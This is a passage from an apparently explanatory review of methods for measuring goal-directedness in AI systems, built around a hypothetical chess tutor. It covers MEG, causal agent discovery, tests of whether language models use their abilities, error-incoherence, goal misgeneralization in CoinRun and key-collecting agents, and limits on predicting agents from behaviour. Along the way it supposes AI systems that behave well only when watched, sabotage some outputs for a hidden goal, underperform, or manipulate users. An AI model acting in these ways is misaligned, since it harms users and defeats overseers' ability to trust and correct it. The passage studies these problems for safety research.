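A 2018 forerunner, *Agents and Devices* by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, did make that kind of comparison. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the test calculates the probability that an observed system is a goal-directed "agent" as opposed to "just a device". It gives simpler utility functions a higher starting probability, and it assumes that an agent acts at random a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise takes the best action. The levelling rule is so short that a device following it might seem about as likely as an agent that wants level games. The answer would then depend heavily on the starting probabilities.

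### Pseudo-terminal goals

The tutor's score for levelling also does not show whether it wants level games for their own sake or to keep the child playing. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this is hard to find out. Suppose the tutor's moves affect whether the child comes back only through whether the game stays level. Once we know that the game stayed level, the moves give us no more information about whether the child will return. The subgoal then *screens off* the final goal, and the theorem implies that the tutor's behaviour will look at least as directed at level games as at the child's return. MacDermott and colleagues call such a subgoal a *pseudo-terminal goal*.

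The proof converts any utility function for the final goal into one for the subgoal. Suppose a return is worth 1, and the child comes back after 90% of level games and 60% of lopsided ones. A level game is worth 0.9 and a lopsided game 0.6. Any policy has the same expected utility whether the observer counts returns or uses these two values, so the most random policy at each level of success is also the same. A prediction based on the child's return therefore has an equally good counterpart based on level games. In this example, the tutor scores 0.19 towards both goals. The scores are equal because the measure does not depend on the scale of a utility function, so values of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same result as 1 and 0.

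The two goals lead to different moves if the children differ. Suppose half of them find level games dull and come back more often after lopsided ones, whoever wins, and the tutor can tell which children these are. A tutor that wanted children to return would unbalance its games with these children and level them with the rest. If it chose the right kind of move 80% of the time in both groups, it would play the levelling move in half of all positions. Its score towards levelling would be zero. Its score towards the child's return would still be 0.19 if the percentages were the same as before, but reversed for the children who prefer lopsided games. Level games no longer screen off the child's return from the tutor's move, because the child's taste affects both.

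MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed with respect to tomorrow, so observers need not wait a week for evidence. This holds if "tomorrow" includes everything through which today's actions could affect next week. But the theorem also makes it hard to establish how far ahead a system's goals extend. A system that looks strongly directed at tomorrow's results may care about nothing later, or it may want those results for the sake of something a year away. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the difference between these two cases.

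### Where the score can mislead

The score depends on which outcomes the observer measures. If the tutor were trying to make lessons last exactly half an hour, an observer who recorded only the state of the game might find little sign of any goal. But any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score if the observer counts the system's actions as the outcome, because exactly those actions maximise some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. They advise treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide.

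The scores also depend on the positions each system plays from. A tutor that was always behind would score 0.19 towards both winning and levelling, because the two goals would favour the same moves. The engine's scores would change if it played whole games by itself, since it would soon be ahead almost all the time. Suppose it is ahead in 90% of its positions. It then plays the levelling move only 10% of the time, and its score towards levelling is 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.69, or about 0.37. This score is high because the engine reliably avoids level games, and the measure gives reliable avoidance the same score as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

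Because of this sensitivity, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's surroundings might separate its true goals from those that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

Finally, the method takes more work in a real game than in the two-move version of the tutor, which needs only a pocket calculator. Each move in a real game changes the positions that follow, so the observer has to be able to run many different policies in the same environment, and a record of past games is not enough. If the observer doesn't know which goal to test, an algorithm can search through possible utility functions, but it may miss the best one. MacDermott and colleagues tried their algorithms only on a grid of 40 squares.

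### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns granularity, or how finely an observer describes a goal. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese might want that piece or any cheese, might want to eat it now or later, or might only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For any goal that an observer can state as a list of conditions, there is another with one more condition, and it is hard in general to tell the two apart.

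In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent on a windy grid had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. The researchers made the goal area one, two, three or four squares long, calculated the best policy for each length, and scored how strongly the agent's behaviour suggested that it was pursuing the goal. The score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. When the scoring algorithm could choose the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for all four lengths. The best policy always headed for the nearest squares of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted the agent's behaviour better than the one the researchers had given it.

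A defender of measurement can answer that two different goals usually lead to different actions in some situations, and an observer can check those situations. If someone suggests that the tutor wants level games only while both queens are on the board, the observer can collect positions in which the levelling move trades off the queens. If the tutor plays that move 80% of the time there too, the simpler goal predicts its play better. No record can rule out every extra condition, but people worried about a particular system usually have specific conditions in mind, such as whether it behaves well only while somebody is watching.

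Rajcic and Søgaard's second argument concerns agents that respond to each other. They put two mice on a grid with cheese at one end. The mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that sees its rival turn away has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagram of causes now contains a loop, and the standard method of calculating probabilities no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they require further assumptions about how the mice reason, and the calculation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

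An observer can partly solve this problem too, by holding one mouse's policy fixed, treating it as part of the surroundings, and scoring the other mouse. The calculations for the chess tutor already do this, because the child across the board helps determine which positions arise. The loop also disappears if each mouse sees only the other's earlier moves. However, a score calculated with the opponent's policy fixed applies only against that opponent. A tutor that seems to aim for even games against beginners might seem to have a different goal against an adult.

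Both arguments rest on the philosophical point that if attributing a goal is justified because it helps with prediction, several attributions can be right at once, each in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property the system has by itself. They would rather study how AI systems' behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

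This is partly right, but much about the measures is still objective. Two observers who agree on the decision, the candidate goal and the setting will calculate the same number, and neither can make the tutor score 0.69 towards winning by preferring that answer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if the people who use them state their assumptions. They rule out giving a single figure for how goal-directed the tutor is without specifying the goal or the setting.

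Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to relative accounts because they make agency a fact about the observer's perspective rather than the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, pointing out that the best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, so results alone are a poor guide to what a player can do. Results are a poor guide to goals too, because a system may miss an outcome it is aiming at. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information, so a tutor with fixed rules would not qualify, however high its score.

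### Unable or unwilling

The tutor misses the levelling move 20% of the time. It may be unable to find the move in those positions, or it may find it and play something else. MEG is 0.19 in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as follows:

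goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if it does badly. Suppose someone tests the tutor separately by asking it to point out the levelling move. If it is right every time, its goal-directedness towards levelling is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If it is right only 80% of the time, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because it already does as well as it can. Its score for winning is zero, although the engine inside the tutor can always find the strongest move.

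Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a second task, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. A third task added building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these. Each model attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

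To find out what a model could do, the researchers gave it the parts of each task separately. In the tallest-tower task, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. To take invented figures, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builders' towers 17 cm and the model's 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

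Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built poorly matched towers anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

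The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in two further tests of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and how many measurements it took of a single block. This suggests that the ranking reflects something fairly general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

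Some of the shortfall could have other causes. Models often get worse as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they managed the whole task themselves, which suggests that length was not the main problem. A model might also fail to see how the parts fit together, though the records showed that the models nearly always had the right idea. Developers may also have trained the models to answer briefly or finish quickly, in which case a model that stops after one measurement could be pursuing that goal very well. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not whether it is pursuing another.

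The results matter for systems made of modules because a model that can estimate heights, plan arrangements and build towers does not necessarily combine those abilities to pursue a larger goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a possible source of error, so it starts with standard tests of what its agent can do. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that did not make the task harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it.

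### Whether a model's choices fit together

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that nobody gave the model. The researchers asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, and tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers and whether the models' preferences followed the rules of expected utility. They found that more capable models gave more consistent answers, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge in AI as it becomes more capable. They doubt that correcting a model's outward behaviour will be enough, so they recommend that developers study and shape its values directly.

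Consistency of this kind is evidence because the answers could easily have been inconsistent. With three options there are three pairs to compare and eight possible sets of answers. Two of the eight form a cycle, like the majority vote on the tutor's lessons, and the other six fit a utility function, so a model that answered at random would look consistent 75% of the time. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and random answers would fit a single ranking about once in ten million attempts.

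But consistency can have several sources. A more capable model understands the questions better, which alone would make its answers more consistent. Similarly, a stronger chess player's moves are more consistent than a beginner's, even if both want to win equally. A model trained on human writing could also reproduce a consistent set of opinions from that writing. The researchers themselves ask whether models are "merely parroting opinions", and a good fit to a utility function does not rule this out.

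The method also relies on what models say they prefer. This comes close to measuring a language model's directedness towards its own text, which MacDermott and colleagues warned against, although the test is less empty than their extreme case because a model's answers could form cycles and fail it. Suppose a developer gave the chess tutor a chat program that ranked a level game above a win and a win above a loss in every comparison. Those answers would fit a utility function perfectly, but they would reveal how the tutor chose its moves only if the chat program were connected to the levelling rule.

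### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from failures. A model that keeps failing in the same way might be pursuing the wrong goal. One that fails differently each time looks more like what they call a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

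*Bias* is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around their average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose the tutor scores 1 for each levelling move and 0 for any other. If it faces the same position repeatedly and levels the game 80% of the time, its average score is 0.8. The bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of the total error of 0.20. When the engine is ahead, it always plays something other than the levelling move, so its error there is entirely bias and its error-incoherence is zero.

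Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer and on software repairs that took more actions.

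Harder questions usually prompt longer reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as those with less, but much more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. Averaging several answers also reduced it, cutting the variance in proportion to the number of answers without changing the bias. A system that acts in the world can seldom average its attempts, because it usually cannot undo one and try again.

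Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased from about 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the networks improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

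Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI's failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal will be less likely. But their measure can count consistent pursuit of a wrong goal as incoherence. Suppose a coding system sabotages 5% of its programs, always for the same purpose, and writes the other 95% perfectly. If a sabotaged program scores 0 and a good one 1, the bias² is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Variance makes up 95% of the error, so the system would count as 95% incoherent even though all its failures served a single goal. On any single task that a system either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the success rate. This cannot explain all the results, since Qwen3's errors on easy questions became less incoherent as the models improved. Still, it is a reason not to treat random-looking failures as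 proof that no goal lies behind them.

### Whether the studies conflict

*Utility Engineering* reports that models become more coherent as they improve, and *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that on hard questions they often become less so. The two studies use "coherent" for different things. Error-incoherence is a share of the error that remains, and it can rise while a model becomes steadier, as in this invented example:

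| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model's results scatter only half as much, but its error-incoherence has doubled because its bias has fallen even further.

A model can also give different answers to the same question and still have preferences that fit together. Suppose it chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 84% of the time. Utilities of about 1.7 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C account for all three figures under the rule MEG uses for imperfect policies, with β set to 1.

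Everitt and colleagues' findings are compatible with either study. A model could have consistent preferences between outcomes and still build towers that turn out differently each time because it takes too few measurements of each block.

The studies differ in what they expect of future systems. *Utility Engineering* warns of values that emerge without anyone choosing them, while Hägele and colleagues think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is the less likely way for advanced AI to fail. In their most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. They chose the question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so the example doesn't show that models lack stable preferences in general. They also believe the objectives in their tasks were close to what people wanted. They expect systematic error to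 dominate as a model becomes more capable if its developers trained it on a badly chosen objective.

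## Changing the consequences and watching for adaptation

An experimenter can create situations in which two possible goals call for different actions, while an observer who only records behaviour has to wait for them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

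Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that the 2018 agents-and-devices test could mistake the rock for an agent because the test is based only on what a system actually does.

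### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse heads right, it can succeed by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70. Changing either probability can change the best direction:

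| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to turning left if one of the probabilities changes and it has a chance to find out. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would look just as sensible under the original conditions, but it would never switch.

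Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable to describe such experiments. *Object-level variables* record which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese in a single trial. Each has a *mechanism variable*, the rule for how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is and how likely the cheese is to be in each place. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If an experimenter instead puts sand on the ice for a long series of trials, this changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from experience.

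The procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

1. The experimenter varies one mechanism while holding all the others fixed except the mouse's decision rule, and checks whether that rule changes. It responds both to the slipperiness and to the odds on the cheese.
2. For each response, the experimenter removes the later effects of the outcome concerned. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the slipperiness. Its position was therefore only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the response to the cheese survives this step.
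3. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. The mouse should now stop responding to the odds on the cheese. If its rule still changed, it would be changing for some reason other than the results of its choices.
4. A response that survives step 2 and disappears in step 3 links a decision to a utility. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

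The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is neither. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under several assumptions. The most demanding are that the experimenter can change every mechanism at will, and that every agent learns of each change and then does whatever is best for its goal. Software simulations come closest to meeting these conditions.

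### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement learning systems contain an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple version that acts only once. The critic supplies a number for each possible action, the actor picks an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. They model the actor as wanting only to follow the critic's advice, so its utility is the critic's number for the action it picks. The critic wants that number to match the reward:

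critic's utility = −(reward − estimate for the chosen action)²

Suppose the left corridor leads to a room with a reward of 2 and the right corridor leads to a room with a reward of 5. The critic has learned both rewards, so the actor goes right. An experimenter then swaps the corridors' destinations but holds the critic's estimates fixed. The actor still goes right, because going right still has the higher estimate, but the critic's utility falls from 0 to −(2 − 5)² = −9. If the experimenter lets the critic learn the new rewards, its estimates change to 5 for left and 2 for right, and the actor starts going left.

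The critic responds directly to how actions affect the world, while the actor responds only through the critic. The procedure finds two agents because the actor's decision is linked only to the critic's estimate, and the critic's decision is linked only to the critic's own accuracy.

An observer who leaves out the critic and records only the action, the state and the reward sees the system change from going right to going left after the swap. This observer instead finds one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both this description and the one that includes the critic as accurate, although this one is less detailed.

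Neither module has the reward as its goal. The actor's utility would be high if the critic's estimates were wildly inflated, and the critic's would be highest if it accurately predicted a terrible result. Yet together they adapt in whatever way brings more reward. Someone who checked each module separately for this goal would not find it, and could wrongly conclude that the system didn't have it either.

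Kenton and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to them that one could plausibly draw the system with the critic as its only agent. The usual analysis of that diagram wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Their two-agent diagram avoids the mistake, but they note that capturing the joint influence of the actor and critic would require a new concept.

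The number of agents and the goal therefore both depend on which variables the observer includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and it gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the observer leaves out the readings, the goal becomes the thermometer itself, which is compatible with the first answer.

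The procedure has a more serious problem when two agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues consider a person who acts on their own preferences and a robot that watches the person and then tries to satisfy those preferences. The procedure wrongly merges the two into one agent. It would probably do the same to a human and an engine playing advanced chess as a team, so it can't yet distinguish a part that shares the whole's goal from a part that isn't an agent at all.

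### Experiments on the chess tutor

The chess tutor is built rather like the actor and critic, with the engine supplying the numbers. Two experiments would show what each part responds to.

In one case, the child starts to quit after level games. Nothing about chess has changed, so the engine's scores should stay the same. As with the children who found level games dull, only a tutor that wants the child to return should stop keeping the games level, if it can learn about the change.

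In the other, stalemate becomes a win for the player who delivers it. The engine's scores should change first, because some positions that were once drawn are now winning. The tutor's moves should change only as a result. If the developer gave the tutor's code the old scores, it would still play the old moves, just as the actor keeps going right while the critic's estimates are fixed.

| Change | Engine's scores | Tutor that wants level games | Tutor that wants the child to return |
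|---|---|---|---|
| The child starts to quit after level games | Stay the same | Keeps levelling | Stops levelling |
| Stalemate becomes a win | Change first | Finds new levelling moves from the new scores | Finds new levelling moves from the new scores |

The developer could also apply the test for means and ends. Suppose the child's parents promise that the child will come every week, whatever happens in the games. A tutor that levelled games only to bring the child back would no longer have a reason to level them, but it might continue because it would have no reason to stop. The developer then has to make another change, such as introducing the new stalemate rule. If the tutor adjusts its moves to keep the games level, that suggests it wants level games for their own sake.

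Even this result could mislead. In the version of the tutor that stores a target score of zero and checks each week whether the child has come back, level games are a subgoal. But while the child keeps coming, the tutor will use the engine's new scores to keep hitting its target, so the procedure would count level games as a goal in their own right. It wrongly assumes that a system always does what is best for its goals, whereas this program re-evaluates level games only when a child fails to appear.

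### Thermostats and frozen policies

The stalemate experiment also assumes that the engine can learn the new rule. An ordinary engine has the rules of chess written into its code. Unless someone edits that code, the engine will keep scoring positions under the old rule and will get some of them wrong.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent under their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

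"Discovering Agents" counts the training process as an agent for most systems that developers train by reinforcement learning, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy itself usually doesn't count as an agent.

This may be the least satisfying part of the definition. A frozen policy can still steer towards an outcome that nobody wants, and it can harm people even if the definition treats the training process as the real agent. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include that process.

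Whether a recommendation system adapts to its influence on people can depend on whether we count the process that builds its user model as part of the system. Suppose the system chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Some researchers have argued that this design gives the system no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions, since its reward depends on the model and not on the real user. But developers commonly build such a model from records of what users clicked in the past. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole is therefore adapting to how its recommendations influence people.

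For a language model, freezing the policy makes less difference. Even with its weights fixed, a model that is told the heater now cools the room may leave the heater off. The rule that turns its inputs into actions has not changed, but it already covers how to respond to such news. An experimenter can therefore test for adaptation by describing a new consequence to the model, much as one would with a person.

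### Food that makes a rat ill

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone trained a language model. A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it expects and wants the food, or out of habit. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported a way to tell the difference, now called *outcome devaluation*. Two reviews, *Place vs. Response Learning* and *Investigating habits*, describe the usual procedure:

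1. The rat learns to press a lever to get food.
2. The experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel ill, so that it comes to dislike the food.
3. They return the rat to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. The experimenters withhold the food in the last step because a rat that received it could learn that pressing now has an unpleasant result. To press less without that experience, the rat has to combine what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food.

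The result depends on how much training the rat has had. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's discovery that moderately trained rats reduce their pressing but extensively trained rats don't, a finding that later studies repeated. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a more recent, gentler method, in which mice had 45 minutes before each test to fill up on either the flavour they had been working for or another one. After limited training, they pressed the lever less if they had just filled up on the flavour it used to deliver.

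An animal can therefore start doing something to reach a goal and later do it out of habit, while its behavior looks much the same under normal conditions.

One animal can also show both at once. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value, but went less often to the tray where the food used to arrive. The drop in visits shows that they had come to dislike the food. The question of whether these rats wanted the food therefore has no single answer, and the same may be true of an AI system made of several modules. When the experimenters started delivering the food again, the rats that had received only saline pressed less, so a test with food could easily have hidden the habit.

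Outcome devaluation is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' test. They measure a policy after the system has finished learning about a change, so a habit would count as adapting if bad results eventually ended it. Devaluation shows whether the system takes the outcome into account before it has tried the action again. To test the tutor this way, a developer could give it evidence that level games drive this child away, then watch the next game. The tutor with the weekly check would keep levelling the games until the child stopped coming.

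### Keys without chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related test on artificial agents. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened but none for collecting keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. An agent that wanted keys would therefore have behaved much like one that wanted to open chests.

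The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were pictures of the ones it already had.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent reached them more often than it opened chests. Like the overtrained rats, the agent kept doing something that had stopped being useful. But it also found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen, which takes more than a fixed habit, so it seems to have adopted a subgoal as a goal.

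Another of their experiments tests a real actor and critic. In a game called CoinRun, the agent was trained to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether a coin was present or not. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to a position just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Although training had used the critic's estimates to shape the actor, the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Nobody could have predicted what the whole agent would do from the critic alone.

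These agents were fairly simple networks, each trained on a single game. Later work has concentrated on why such failures occur and how to prevent them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the same corner. Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1, the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, and training stops when the mouse's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may end with a mouse that does this.

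Their remedy is to choose training mazes by *regret*, the difference between the mouse's score and the best score possible in that maze. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the training program will keep choosing mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.02 of the best on this measure is also within 0.02 of the best under any new mixture of the same mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced an agent with the wrong goal. The approach also needs a reliable reward in the unusual mazes, which may be hard to provide for more complicated tasks. Langosco and colleagues had already found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal.

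*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that examples like these tell us much about advanced AI, because many of them rely on very simple systems and any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This is a fair point about what models understand, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. A language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* was influenced by a key that had no use. That is still far from the catastrophic pursuit of a wrong goal, which is what the sceptical argument is mainly about.

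AI systems can also confuse means with ends when they learn what *people* want. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might prefer the taste, or she might be eating them for her health. Common methods for learning from people's choices do not separate these explanations, and in some environments an assistant that treats the means as an end will produce very bad results. A version of outcome devaluation would help here too. If Alice learned that the vegetables did nothing for her health and started ordering ice cream, the assistant could infer that she had been eating them for her health.

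### What behaviour leaves open

Even if experiments establish a system's goal, its behaviour in a new setting also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can predict from a system's past behaviour. The paper assumes that the system has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses whatever that model implies is best. It also assumes that the system knows the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

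Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree exactly about the original patients but disagree about the new ones:

| Patients | World model | Helped by A | Helped by B | AI's choice |
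|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 40% | 60% | B |
| Taking the other drug | First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Taking the other drug | Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The AI has the same goal in every row. An observer who knew that goal and had watched every decision about the original patients could not predict which treatment the AI would choose for the new ones.

Only 40% of the original patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment A helped half of them, or 20% of all patients, and treatment B helped them all. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. If A helped all of them and B helped none, A would help 80% of all patients and B would help 40%. If the reverse were true, A would help 20% and B would help 100%.

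An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other would be better even in its worst case. If patients who naturally have that blood pressure made up more than two thirds of the original group, and their success rates were the same, B would certainly be better. If they made up 90%, B would help at least 90% of the new patients and A at most 55%. Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the general condition for ruling out a decision this way.

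They also show that watching a system in several settings, including ones where experimenters have fixed some of the conditions, can narrow the possibilities. But if the system learns only that its surroundings have changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. The medical AI might have developed its own idea of health that only partly matches the one its developers measure. If the AI considers at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the developers' measure to be healthy, the observer can still set some limits on its preferences. In the original example, the AI might believe that B would do worse than A by up to 40 percentage points. With the uncertain goal, the calculated limit rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, they can't set a useful limit.

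The tutor's developer could run into the same problem after establishing that the tutor wants the child to return. Suppose a school installs the tutor in a classroom where children can watch each other play. Whether the tutor keeps the games even will depend on what it believes about children who lose, or win easily, in front of their friends. Even many lessons at home would reveal little about those beliefs. A trial in one classroom would help, and so would knowing more about the tutor's world model. Bellot and colleagues trace the remaining uncertainty to what the observer doesn't know about a system's internal mechanisms, and show that even partial knowledge of how its model connects causes and effects can improve the predictions.

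## Looking for goals inside trained networks

If a neural network replaces the chess tutor's levelling rule, no line of code specifies a target. Researchers can still record the network's internal activity as it picks a move, edit that activity and see what changes. What they should look for depends on how a trained network stores a goal, if it stores one.

### A separate place for goals

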